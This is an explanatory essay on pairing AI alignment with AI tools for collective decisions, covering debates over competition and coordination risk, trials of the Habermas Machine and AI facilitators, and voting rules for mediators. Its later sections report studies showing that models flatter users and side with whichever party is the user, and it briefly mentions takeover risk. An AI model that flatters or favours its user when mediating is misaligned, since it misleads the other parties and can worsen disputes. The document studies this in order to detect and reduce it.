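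Christiano also thought competition would erode human values very slowly. An owner who spends money on human welfare has less to reinvest than a rival who spends nothing on it. Suppose everyone earns the same return, most owners reinvest 99% of their income, and one reinvests 95%. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, that owner's wealth has grown by a factor of 10,000^(0.95/0.99), or about 6,900, so their share of the total has fallen by about a third. Christiano's own rough figure was a half. Critch expected ruthless companies to have a larger advantage early on, when each step might be too small to alarm a regulator but the steps would add up.

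Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, doubted that governments would stand by, because the United States and China regulate companies for reasons much less serious than extinction, and honest AI advisers would warn their leaders. A bargain seems feasible because so few governments would need to agree, unless small companies or countries caught up with the great powers first.

But even capable bargainers can fail to reach a deal. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes two AI systems that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a contested resource. If verifying the other's commitment takes time, both may lock in these incompatible demands before either finds out. This could happen even if each system is loyal to its principal. Christiano has also listed rash binding commitments among the problems that deserve work besides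 alignment.

### How likely is each kind of failure?

Much of the disagreement is about the relative size of the risks. Critch thought an existential catastrophe was most likely to come from problems other than misalignment between a system and its user or creator. In 2021, Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that rival cultures would gradually give up control and safety until humanity died out this century, and at most about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single power.

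Shah ranked the risks differently. Shah had estimated a 10% risk of existentially bad alignment failures if people concerned about the long-term future did nothing extra. Shah thought the risk was that low mainly because companies have strong incentives to make AI do what users want, and Critch relies on the same incentives. Shah suggested that they might therefore agree about alignment but disagree about governance, where Shah was much more optimistic that ordinary solutions would be enough.

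These numbers are judgments with no experiment behind them. The closest thing to a calculation is Critch's point about scale. If society hands a million consequential tasks to AI systems, each task has to be 99.99994% safe for even a 55% chance that none ends in disaster, since 0.9999994^1,000,000 is about 0.55. Small imperfections in alignment could therefore matter a great deal. But the calculation assumes that failures are independent and that any one would be irreversible. Courts, product recalls and elections help people correct mistakes before they become irreversible, so the calculation also supports the case for good institutions.

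### Letting AI compete while people think

Christiano hopes alignment will do more than produce better assistants. In a 2021 essay, Christiano contrasts deliberation (thinking, learning, talking and resolving disagreements) with competition (making money, campaigning, advertising and fighting wars). Competition can push people to adopt whichever ideology spreads best, or to hand power to whichever AI is available first. Christiano wants to keep competition from determining what people end up valuing, and calls this decoupling deliberation from competition.

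Pausing competition until rivals settle their disagreements would be hard, because they would have to stop both war and any economic development that might later give one side an advantage. Aligned AI might make a pause unnecessary. Suppose each of two rival communities has an AI system that earns money for it and keeps it safe. The systems compete at full speed while the people live recognisable lives and change their minds at their own pace. When a community knows what it wants, it tells its system how to use the gains. This requires aligned systems, because misaligned ones would use the gains for other ends.

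Persuasion is one problem that Christiano doesn't think intent alignment addresses, and he knows of no clean answer. The communities need to talk to learn from each other and reconcile their wishes, but they could use the same conversations to manipulate each other. That gives each a reason to become smarter faster, which could mean trusting AI too early. The communities could deliberate separately, but they would learn less from each other and might be hostile when they met again. They could also agree on rules against manipulation, though whoever has the most money for advertising would have a reason to resist.

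The other gap Christiano identifies is that the balance of power can shift. While nobody knows who will come out ahead, Ivo and Selim would both gladly promise to treat the weaker side with respect. If their systems compete faster than the two sides can negotiate, one side may be far ahead before they agree on anything, and it would then have much less reason to promise. The neighbours' coin toss also depended on neither of them knowing who would lose next time. Christiano suggests a quick minimal agreement, such as not looking at the results of the competition until they reach a fuller one, but admits that such ideas are "pretty weird".

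Decoupling could also go too far by removing the check that competition places on bad thinking. A community that keeps making mistakes about the world normally loses influence to others. If an AI system protects the community's wealth whatever it believes, the community can put enormous resources into a senseless project. A careful community would look for choices that would have lost it influence in open competition, and ask whether it still endorsed them. Christiano suspects that most people are not so careful, and he would consider keeping some safe forms of competition, such as countries trying to be good places to live.

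The balance-of-power problem is perhaps the best reason in the exchange for starting early, even though Critch's opponent raised it. People can most easily agree to share power before they know who will have it. If a clear winner emerges when aligned AI arrives, the AI's help with negotiation may come too late.

### The argument for pairing, premise by premise

The case for pairing the two kinds of work needs five premises:

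1. Developers will sell intent-aligned AI widely, so people with conflicting aims will have powerful systems.
2. Existing institutions, with only those systems to help them, would handle the conflicts badly enough to put humanity at serious risk.
3. AI tools for collective decisions would lower that risk in ways that ordinary reform could not.
4. People have to do this work in advance and cannot leave it to future aligned AI.
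5. Too little of the work will happen without a deliberate effort.

If all five are true, AI safety must pair work on intent alignment with work on AI tools for collective decisions.

Critch's writing supports all of them. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, questioned premise 1, the wide spread of aligned AI. Kosoy argued that if one project gets far enough ahead, whoever controls it has all the power, so what matters is who controls it. A later forum post, *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, accepts that aligned AI could spread, but it concludes that humanity could probably survive if a few governments controlled a handful of superintelligent systems, which suggests limiting their number.

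Christiano and Shah mainly reject premise 2, that institutions would fail badly enough to endanger humanity. The argument depends most on this premise, which also has the least evidence. Experiments show that today's agents coordinate badly without common rules, and gradual disempowerment is one way institutions could slowly fail people, but neither establishes that societies with aligned AI would fail to correct course. If institutions became worse without endangering humanity, the tools would still be worth building, but "must" would be too strong.

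Christiano accepts part of premise 3. He thinks AI that is better at guiding society could be a great help, but he doubts that social choice research is the way to get it. Trials of the tools can test premise 3 much more directly than they can test a forecast of extinction.

Kosoy and Shulman object to premise 4, that the work can't wait. They argue that once individual systems are aligned and clever enough, they could work out how to cooperate. This is plausible for technical methods. An AI system could prove that a voting rule resists manipulation, and people could check the proof. But people also have to decide what they want from a voting rule, and Critch is right that they will judge an AI's suggestions better if they have already thought about what they want.

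Premise 5, that too little will happen without a deliberate effort, met the least resistance, but Critch's own forecast weakens it a little. Critch rated the neglect of computational social choice at 7 out of 10 in 2015 and expected it to fall to 4 by 2030, as the public pressed technology companies to make decisions for whole societies.

### Institutions, tools and researchers

Calls to pair intent alignment with work on institutions can mix up three claims: that institutions need strengthening, that AI tools are the way to do it, and that alignment researchers should build those tools.

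Christiano and Critch agree that institutions need strengthening, but a stronger institution is an improvement only if it serves people well. Daniel Filan, another commenter, cautioned that many demands for regulation are unjust or ineffective. Established companies can influence a regulator until its rules mostly keep out newcomers. Filan therefore wanted researchers to support only legitimate demands.

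Whether AI tools are the right way to strengthen an institution depends on the job. Koen Holtman, who once worked for a medical equipment company, pointed out that such companies must already document their development and quality checks for a regulator, who can keep a product off the market. Governments could apply the same rules to companies that build powerful AI without inventing anything new. The case for new tools is stronger where the difficulty is the number of people, options or messages. But building these tools still requires alignment research. As Nisan noted, an AI system that helps two people write a contract within a third person's rules has to be good at doing what people want.

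Most of the disagreement was over the claim that alignment researchers should build the tools, and the positions moved closer in 2021. Critch said the aim was to encourage work on both problems, at a time when almost everyone worried about extinction from AI was working on alignment. Christiano denied that alignment was necessarily the most important problem to work on, but still ranked social choice and multi-agent research well below it. Shah still guessed that an extra technical researcher would do more good in alignment, but had come to think that this difference mattered less than which problem the researcher found more interesting. Christiano probably still sees misalignment as the nearer danger, since he warned in November 2026 of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years.

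## Can an AI mediator help a small group agree?

The case for pairing alignment with work on institutions assumes that AI tools can ease conflicts in ways that ordinary reform cannot. This is convenient to test in small groups, because researchers can run hundreds of them, give only some an AI system, and compare the results. The best-known tool of this kind is the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator from Google DeepMind named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

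People liked the machine's statements and agreed somewhat more after discussing them. Later trials, in which an AI system joined a live conversation, gave mixed results. Hardly anyone in any of these trials had much personally at stake.

### From private opinions to a group statement

Human mediators sometimes meet each party separately and then propose something that all of them might accept. The Habermas Machine does this in writing. If Ivo, Marta and Selim used it to discuss their vacant site, it would work like this:

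1. Each neighbour privately writes a short paragraph giving an opinion and the reasons for it. In the experiments, people had five minutes and wrote 65 words on average.
2. A language model reads the paragraphs and drafts 16 statements that might speak for the whole group.
3. A second, smaller model predicts how each neighbour would rank the 16 drafts, judging by what that neighbour wrote.
4. The machine treats the predicted rankings as votes and holds an election. Its voting rule, the Schulze method, picks the draft that would beat every other draft one-to-one, if there is one. Near-identical drafts do not split the vote.
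5. The machine repeats the process to produce a few winning drafts. The neighbours rank these themselves, and the same rule picks one.
6. Each neighbour privately writes a critique of that statement.
7. The machine drafts revised statements using the critiques, and the neighbours vote again. Finally, they say whether they prefer the revised winner or the original.

The second model scores each statement separately for each person, unlike the reward models in standard chatbot training. The formula for predicting preferences is the same, except that r(i, y), the score of statement y for person i, replaces r(y). Disagreements therefore remain in the individual scores until the election, when an explicit voting rule settles them. Another rule might pick a different statement, so choosing the rule is also a decision about whose wishes count.

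One discussion takes about 15 minutes. Participants account for most of that time, because the machine writes its drafts in seconds. *Habermolt* (2026), which presents a system of AI delegates, points out that an AI mediator does not reduce the reading and writing that participants have to do.

### What the 2024 experiments found

Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups of six, with one member of each group acting as mediator. The mediators were not professionals, but they received some training and could earn a bonus of up to roughly half their basic pay for writing statements that the group preferred. The other members preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were about 20 words longer on average, which helped them, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.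 Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

The machine did modestly better than amateur mediators, who had no critique round. This is little evidence of how it would compare with an experienced mediator, who could normally also ask questions and revise a proposal.

Critiques did improve the machine's own statements. In three further sets of groups, with 1,692 participants in total, people preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. This might have been only because they had put more work into it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which everyone wrote critiques but the machine used them for only some of the statements. People ranked those statements higher than the others.

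After the discussions, people also agreed more about the issue itself. The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the smaller side's percentage from the larger side's, so a group of five scored 20 points if it split three to two and 60 if it split four to one. The score rose by about 8 points on average, which is equivalent to one person turning a three-to-two split into four to one in one of every five discussions. In one set of groups, the share of discussions that ended with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

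Agreement did not change in 75 groups whose members read and rated one another's opinions instead of group statements. Views also converged when the human mediator's statement beat the machine's, so the benefit may come from this style of mediation and not from AI in particular. No group had an ordinary conversation, so these experiments don't show whether the machine works better than letting five people talk.

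The researchers also checked whether the machine gave minority opinions too little weight. They converted each text into a list of numbers and measured its position on a line between agreeing and disagreeing with a proposal. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, so critiques moved the statements towards the minority's view. People's own opinions more often moved towards the majority, which grew in 29% to 32% of discussions, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

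Finally, the researchers held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to be representative of the UK population. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks in 2023 and discussed nine questions in small groups. Agreement within groups rose here too. On five questions, opinion also shifted in the same direction across the assembly:

| Position | Support before | Support after |
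|---|---|---|
| Try to reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence was weaker for the last three shifts than for the first two, and opinions on Brexit did not move. A biased mediator could also cause shifts like these. The researchers found no sign that groups moved further towards a position when the machine's statements leaned that way, though this doesn't rule out subtler influence. Citizens' assemblies also normally hear from experts, but this one did not.

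### Newer models and live conversations

Both parts of the Habermas Machine were versions of Chinchilla, a language model from 2022. Tessler and colleagues found that their specially trained system did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model that was given only written instructions. Current models write far better than Chinchilla, but the machine also has to predict what each person will endorse, and that may still need special training.

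Some of the machine's design may be unnecessary. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) tested its procedure with Gemma 2 9B, a small open model. A simpler method that keeps the best of several drafts scored higher, and the Habermas procedure did not clearly improve when given up to 50 candidates instead of one. But language models did the scoring, so the result does not show which statements people would prefer.

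Other researchers have put AI facilitators into live group chats to guide the discussion without proposing the terms of an agreement. Two trials used a "hidden profile" task, where each member knows only some of the facts and the group must pool them to find the best option. This task has a right answer, so it tests how well groups share information, not how they handle value conflicts.

*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) studied 281 groups of five, each choosing a city to host a sporting event. The best city had a score of 6 based on its good and bad features, and the runner-up had 2, but the facts each person saw made the runner-up look best. Some groups had GPT-4o as a facilitator, which posted every 90 seconds. Others had a human facilitator, a single message asking people to share what they knew, or no help. GPT-4o got the least active members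 to contribute more, and the groups shared more information. But neither the AI nor the human facilitators significantly improved the final choice.

A trial from November 2026 had more success. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. The facilitator, based on GPT-5, did not know who the best candidate was. After each new message, it rated from 0 to 100 how useful it would be to summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or argue for another option. It stepped in only if one of these scored above 70. With its help, 56.5% of groups made the right choice, compared with 32.6% without it. The result was the same whether the facilitator wrote to the whole group or to members privately.

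Córdova and colleagues counted a decision as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate. Groups with a facilitator were much more likely to vote unanimously, whether or not they were right. But these groups mentioned only slightly more of the private facts about the best candidate, averaging 1.9 with private messages and 2.3 with public ones, compared with 1.7 without a facilitator. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from getting groups to settle on one answer. The result may also have been better than in the GPT-4o trial because the model was newer, the timing was better, the groups were smaller or the task was easier.

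The trial closest to a value conflict found no significant gain in agreement. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) asked groups of three to discuss for five minutes how to divide money among charities. Their answers helped determine how the researchers gave away 7,200 dollars, and groups that agreed more had more influence. In the larger of two studies, 225 groups tried working without a facilitator, with an AI facilitator that summarised, and with one that looked for problems such as hasty agreement. Neither facilitator increased agreement significantly, but there was little room for improvement, since a typical group in the first round already scored about 91 out of 100 for agreement after talking.

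Participants still preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive. But in the transcripts, people's shares of the conversation were no more equal with a facilitator, and they wrote slightly fewer messages. Groups also gave the Global Fund for Women a smaller share of the money, by 5.5 percentage points with one facilitator and 3.8 points with the other. Parisi and colleagues suggest that facilitators made some unusual proposals seem more important by repeating them. Even an accurate summary can therefore influence a decision.

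*Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026), published shortly before the hiring trial, noted that in recent studies, live AI facilitators rarely improved consensus but people liked them anyway. A council that chose a facilitator because residents liked it could therefore easily pick one that did not help. Some developers are careful about live use. The platform in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026) keeps a human involved in most AI interventions during discussions. Some of its prompts inviting participants to speak mention arguments the group has neglected, but only ones that people have checked beforehand. This limits what the AI can introduce, although somebody still has to decide which arguments to include.

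### Preparing people before they talk

An AI system could also help people prepare and then leave the discussion to them. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,173 people in 391 groups of three in the United States. The groups discussed ending federal funding for public broadcasting, work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), or police use of live facial recognition.

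Before the discussion, some participants spent seven minutes chatting with an AI system that asked what they thought, what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. The researchers had instructed it to stay neutral and not push anyone to change their mind. Other participants answered similar questions alone in writing, and a control group watched an unrelated video.

The researchers then scored the discussions on the Discourse Quality Index, whose criteria include justifying a view, respecting counterarguments and looking for consensus. Groups that had talked to the AI system scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the video groups (d = 0.31), so about 62% did better than the median video group. They also scored higher than groups that had reflected in writing (d = 0.27). The gain over the video groups was larger (d = 0.38) when members started on opposite sides,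 and there was no gain when they didn't. Writing alone did not noticeably improve the discussion, and it made people's positions slightly more extreme.

The same AI model, Gemma 4 31B, held the preparatory chats and scored the discussions. Li and colleagues compared its scores with those of another model and had people check 108 messages, and both checks supported the scoring. Still, the chats may have taught participants to argue in a style that this model rewards. A stronger test would be to have people score all the discussions without knowing how each group had prepared.

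The AI chats seem to have led people to reconsider earlier, but not to change their opinions more overall. About 30% of people in the AI condition changed their rating of the policy before the discussion began, compared with 17% in the video condition. By the end, average opinion change was about the same in all three conditions. The AI chats also gave people slightly more empathy for opponents than writing did, but most differences in attitude between conditions had disappeared after the discussion. Li and colleagues think this is because the discussion gave everyone much of what the chats had given some people in advance.

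### Do the effects last?

The studies of the Habermas Machine and of AI-guided reflection measured opinions right after the discussions. A planning agreement has to hold for years, so it matters whether people still accept it after they have talked to their friends.

Research on one-to-one chats gives some reason for caution. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 1,104 Democrats chatted for five minutes with a bot that either explained how Republicans think about environmental policy or talked about cats and dogs. The policy chat made people feel warmer towards Republicans, but a week later most of the effect had faded, and what remained was small (around d = 0.15). *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) also followed people over time after AI dialogues about politics, but its comparison group without AI was too small to provide a reliable baseline.

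Feelings towards a political party differ from support for an agreement that someone helped write. Support for a joint statement might last longer because people can reread it and hold each other to it. They could also come to regret the statement once they see what it requires them to give up. Researchers could ask the same groups a few months later whether they still endorse their statement and have acted on it.

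### Agreeing on a text

The philosopher of technology Henrik Skaug Sætra, in *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM), asks whether the Habermas Machine just finds a compromise in wording while the underlying tensions remain. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, thinks the machine's design places too much value on agreement. The machine's name may not fit either, because the philosopher Alessandro Volpe argues, according to a summary in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), that Habermas did not want deliberation to aim at consensus.

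Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe several views, and that people may endorse it as a fair record of a "settled disagreement". *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) adds that common ground includes things people accept for the sake of a conversation without deeply believing them. A statement could list what the group agrees and disagrees on, and so set the agenda for the next meeting.

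This defence is sensible, but it makes the achievement smaller. If Ivo, Marta and Selim all endorse a statement that they want the site in use by next year but disagree about how, they still have to choose between a park, a clinic and flats. An experiment could test whether such statements help groups choose, though not how much agreement is desirable in a democracy. Some groups would use the machine while others talked for the same length of time, and then all of them would try to make a real decision. Researchers could compare how many reached one and how many still stood by it months later.

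### People who never talk to each other

Users of the Habermas Machine write to it alone and never meet. Sætra argues that this isn't really deliberation, because people build trust and empathy partly by dealing directly with each other's emotions and objections. He also points out that the 2024 experiments did not measure whether participants came to respect one another more. That respect could matter more than the statement for neighbours who will deal with each other again.

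At a 2025 event described in The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025), Michael Henry Tessler accepted that the method is "minimally deliberative" and loses some of what happens face to face. But when people write in private, confident speakers can't dominate and nobody has to state an unpopular opinion in front of the group. Tessler suggested combining AI with ordinary discussion.

The reflection trial is one example of such a combination. *Understanding what citizens think about Antimicrobial Resistance*, a study of public deliberations in six countries, describes another. Groups of eight to ten people talked by video while software managed the speaking order, encouraged quiet members and stepped in when people were rude. Whether using the Habermas Machine without conversation counts as deliberation is partly a question of definition, but an experiment could measure what people lose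 by not talking. Researchers could compare the machine alone with a conversation of the same length, and with a conversation followed by a machine-written statement, then measure trust and how well participants cooperate on a later task.

### Vague statements

All three neighbours could agree that the site should serve the whole community, because each would read this as support for their own plan. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), which reports on work with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, notes that people with different views agree more easily on bland or abstract statements than on concrete ones. A method that selects statements only for agreement will therefore tend to favour vague ones. *Agora* (2026) describes a tool that teaches people to find consensus, and it deals with this problem by scoring a statement's quality separately from its support.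 Its example of a popular but poor statement is "the wage should be fair".

The Habermas Machine selects statements by predicted endorsement, so it has the same weakness. The best evidence in its defence is that outside raters found its statements clearer and more informative than the human mediators'. But the mediators were also trying to win approval, so both sets of statements may have been too vague for a real decision.

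This is probably the easiest criticism to test. Researchers could ask everyone who endorsed a statement what it implies for specific plans, such as a clinic that would take up half the green space. If people from opposite sides endorsed the statement but gave opposite answers, the wording hid their conflict. The machine could also add detail to the statement in stages, and the group could vote on each version to show when it loses support.

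### When something is at stake

Participants in the 2024 experiments knew that their statements would not change the voting age or privatise the health service, so it was easy to be generous and they had little reason to mislead the machine. Tessler and colleagues say that users need to contribute in good faith. If the statement decided what happened to the site, Selim might exaggerate his opinion or reject every draft to get a better one. Revised statements gave extra weight to minority opinions, which might even reward these tactics.

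The charity trial shows that researchers can study these discussions with real money at stake, but no participant stood to lose a home or a business. A stronger test would have groups make a binding decision about how to divide money they could keep. Researchers could privately offer some participants a bonus for a particular outcome and measure how far those people shifted the statement toward it. They could also show people identical statements labelled as the work of a human or an AI system, because Sætra worries that people may examine a text less critically if they think a neutral machine wrote it.

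Experiments cannot show who should control the process. Palomo Hernández points out that an AI model proposed the discussion questions and the designers removed the ones they considered risky. He also argues that Google benefits when the public sees AI as good for democracy. Both are reasons for someone else to run the machine in a real dispute. The neighbours would probably want to write the question themselves, since asking what to build on the site already rules out leaving it empty.

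## What should a mediator aim at when its users disagree?

Even if the neighbours write the question themselves, the mediator still needs a way to decide which answer is best for the group. Intent alignment provides no target when users disagree, so the mediator's designer has to choose one or leave the outcome to chance.

Developers mostly train current models to serve one person at a time. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, point out that chat formats normally have one slot for the user, so a system with several users receives all their messages pasted into that slot. They describe the task of serving everyone as choosing the action a that maximises

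w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + … + wₙUₙ(a),

where Uᵢ(a) is how well the action serves user i and wᵢ is how much that user counts. Separate rules forbid some actions, such as revealing private information. The weights have to come from outside the formula. Without an explicit rule for conflicts, a model may favour whoever writes most assertively. When Yang and colleagues tested 26 models, even leading ones often failed to keep their priorities stable when users' aims conflicted. Those tests had a right answer, because some users outranked others, as a chief executive outranks an engineer. Neighbours have no chief executive.

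An AI delegate doesn't have this problem because it acts for one person. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, a 2026 study of loyalty in AI agents, argues that such an agent should stay loyal to that person even when the other people involved push back. The same loyalty would be a fault in a mediator, so a model that makes a good delegate may need different training or instructions to mediate.

### Four ratings and two statements

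Suppose a fourth neighbour, Nadia, joins Ivo, Marta and Selim, and a mediator drafts two statements. Statement X supports a tall building with a clinic, flats and a roof garden. Statement Y supports a lower building with less of everything. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), Ivo, Marta and Selim rate X at 7, but Nadia, whose windows the tall building would darken, rates X at 2. All four rate Y at 5.

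| Rule | X | Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 3 votes | 1 vote | X |
| Highest sum | 23 | 20 | X |
| Highest product | 686 | 625 | X |
| Highest minimum | 2 | 5 | Y |

Each rule has some merit, but each can go badly wrong. Maximising the sum would still favour X even if Nadia's rating fell to 1. Protecting the worst-off member would favour Y even if a thousand people rated X at 7 and only Nadia objected. A better mediator might find a third statement that everyone loves, but it would still need a rule to recognise that statement as the best.

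Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, made this choice explicit. Their system, a forerunner of the Habermas Machine, also predicted how much each member would agree with each draft, but it combined the predictions into a group score instead of holding an election:

W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

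Here uᵢ is member i's predicted agreement, and α sets how strongly the designer wants to avoid inequality. When α is 0, W is the ordinary average. At α = 1, where the formula would divide by zero, the system uses the geometric mean, which ranks statements in the same order as the product. As α grows, low ratings matter more, until only the lowest one counts. For the four neighbours, the choice switches from X to Y when α is about 1.15, but their ratings don't determine whether α should be 1 or 2.

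When Bakker and colleagues tried different settings with real groups, they found no reliable difference in the average or lowest rating. Drafts that did well on average also tended to please the strongest dissenters. This is encouraging because it suggests that a mediator can sometimes find a statement that is best under every reasonable rule. But about half the questions hadn't divided the groups, and no one stood to lose anything from the outcome. The setting will probably matter more when a group has to choose between a few real plans.

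In *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, Tessler and colleagues explain why the Habermas Machine uses rankings instead of ratings. Like Arrow, they doubt that the strength of different people's preferences can be compared, and they add that ratings may reward people who exaggerate. But rankings would hide how strongly Nadia objects. Tessler and colleagues say designers could adjust the voting rule, for instance to give minorities more influence. An explicit voting rule is better than just telling a chatbot to "be fair."

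### Does the disagreement come back inside the tool?

Großmann objected to human values as a target because they don't define a unique, fixed one. The same objection seems to apply here. Ivo, Marta and Selim have a reason to prefer the sum, while Nadia has a reason to prefer a rule that protects the worst-off member, so their disagreement about the building has become a disagreement about the rule. If they vote on the rule, they need another rule for that vote. The formula also isn't the only place where a designer's views enter. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Palomo Hernández argues that the training data and the optimisation target also reflect a particular idea of what deliberation is for.

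This shows that no mediator is neutral, but not that people have to agree on the correct values before they can use one. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) argues that the central task is to find fair principles that people can endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs, rather than the true moral principles.

The neighbours could apply this idea by agreeing on a procedure. It should be public, so that Nadia can see how her rating affected the result, and contestable, so that she can appeal a mistake to someone other than the mediator's operator. As with the coin toss, the neighbours should accept the procedure before they know whom it will favour.

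Tessler and colleagues describe a real case that worked roughly like this. In the early 2000s, the United States allocated donor kidneys according to time on the waiting list and the years of life a patient could expect to gain. Critics asked whether this was unfair to older people and whether it gave enough weight to medical urgency. After public consultations and many rounds of feedback, a new algorithm weighed ten variables, and doctors and patient groups widely praised it. Nobody had to prove that its ten weights were morally correct. But the process took 20 years. AI could speed up the reading and drafting, but people might still need time to trust a rule that could deny them a kidney.

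LaCroix thinks that fair procedures can reduce conflict over whose values count, but sees three problems that they leave unsolved:

- **Poor measures:** the neighbours might agree to maximise their ratings, although what they really care about is how the building affects their lives for the next thirty years.
- **Missing information:** people may be unable to check whether the system followed the agreed procedure.
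- **Unequal power:** people with more expertise or better access have more influence over the design. If a property developer's architect supplies all the options, equal votes won't make the neighbours equal.

Courts and elections have these problems too, and societies manage them with appeals, audits and further elections. Mediators need similar protections, especially if their results are binding. If a mediator only suggests a statement that people can reject, a less demanding procedure may be enough.

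### Preferences, written values and thick models

Ratings and rankings record preferences. Edelman and colleagues object that preferences mix values with everything else that affects a choice, including impulse, addiction and social pressure. The mediator sees the same 2 from Nadia whether she needs daylight, dislikes Selim or read an alarming post that morning. Her rating also comes without a reason, so the mediator can't tell whether moving the building back three metres would satisfy her.

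Written values can include reasons. Nadia could write that people should be able to enjoy their homes, and a language model could look for plans that respect this. But ordinary text leaves much unspecified. Edelman and colleagues cite a principle from a public exercise in writing rules for AI, "The AI should be fun", which could mean almost anything in practice. A slogan such as "Family Values" might express a considered view about child welfare or only show which political side someone is on.

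Their alternative, a thick model of value, adds structure. It specifies what counts as a value, and may also specify how values support one another or when one improves on another. The most developed example they describe is a "moral graph" by Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues, some of whom also worked on Edelman's paper. It works as follows:

1. A language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion.
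2. It asks what they would pay attention to when choosing a response. Someone who began with "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" might end up attending to whether the girl can talk to trusted people with more life experience.
3. Participants compare pairs of values and judge whether a person who moved from one to the other in this situation would become wiser.
4. An algorithm combines these judgments into a graph and picks out the values that the group considers wisest.

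In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that both the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win. This is good evidence that people can accept a procedure without agreeing on values, although losing an argument about a chatbot's answers matters less than losing the light in your kitchen.

An obvious objection to thick models is that they import the designer's theory. Klingefjord and colleagues define values as criteria that people use when making choices and that are not merely a means to something else. For some believers, obeying scripture is such a value. An interview that turns it into concern for good mentors may replace their view with one that is easier to reconcile with other people's. The third step also assumes that one value can be wiser than another, but some participants may think the two simply conflict.

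Edelman and colleagues admit that they are taking a stance, but compare it to a grammar, which limits the form of sentences without dictating what people say. They also argue that collecting preferences requires a theory, because someone has to decide which of the endless possible comparisons to ask about. The second reply is convincing, since someone had to choose X and Y before the neighbours could rate them. The grammar comparison is weaker, because a definition that filters out scripture or wealth restricts what people can say as well as how they say it.

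Edelman and colleagues also say that thick models are still mostly theoretical. For now, it seems sensible to use them to find proposals and then let people rank those proposals directly. If the interview distorts Nadia's view, she can then reject the bad draft before it becomes a decision made in her name.

### Flattering each side

A mediator can have a good target and still pursue it badly. LaCroix argues that nobody can measure how far a system falls short of a complex social goal, because anyone with a good enough measure could have made it the system's objective. This may be true of fairness as a whole, but researchers can measure particular faults, and flattery is one of the easiest to test.

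Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They also asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with an AI system. Those who talked to a flattering version became more convinced that they were right, and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship than those who talked to a version that didn't flatter. A mediator that spoke to each neighbour privately could therefore make the dispute worse while pleasing everyone. Such flattery seems to be widespread. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) analysed 10,019 conversations and found that an ordinary chatbot tended to agree with users and flatter them in all 30 tasks studied.

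A simple test of a mediator's fairness is to swap the parties. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, wrote up 60 disputes, each with an account from each side. They gave a model both accounts and asked which side it would take, changing only the order of the accounts and which one belonged to the user. Neither change should affect a fair judge's decision. For GPT-4.1, the average effect of being the user was large enough to raise a party's chance of winning an evenly balanced case from about 1% to about 99%. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, was even more biased.

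Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic made it favour the other side instead. Labelling the parties with random letters, so that the model couldn't tell which one was the user, worked better. When the models could see a blinded copy's answer and overrule it, they usually followed it, but more often when it favoured the user. If possible, a mediator should therefore never learn which party is its customer, though in a small group it may be able to guess from the details. Both models are now old, and a one-word verdict is much simpler than a proposal, so developers should repeat the test on the mediators they plan to use.

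Even when users' names are hidden, a mediator can still tell how many people hold each view. In moral dilemmas without a right answer, *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) found that more capable models resisted a majority but gave in to unanimous opposition. To check for this in a mediator, researchers could keep the arguments the same and change only how many people make them. The result should change only as much as the group's chosen rule requires.

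### Political slant

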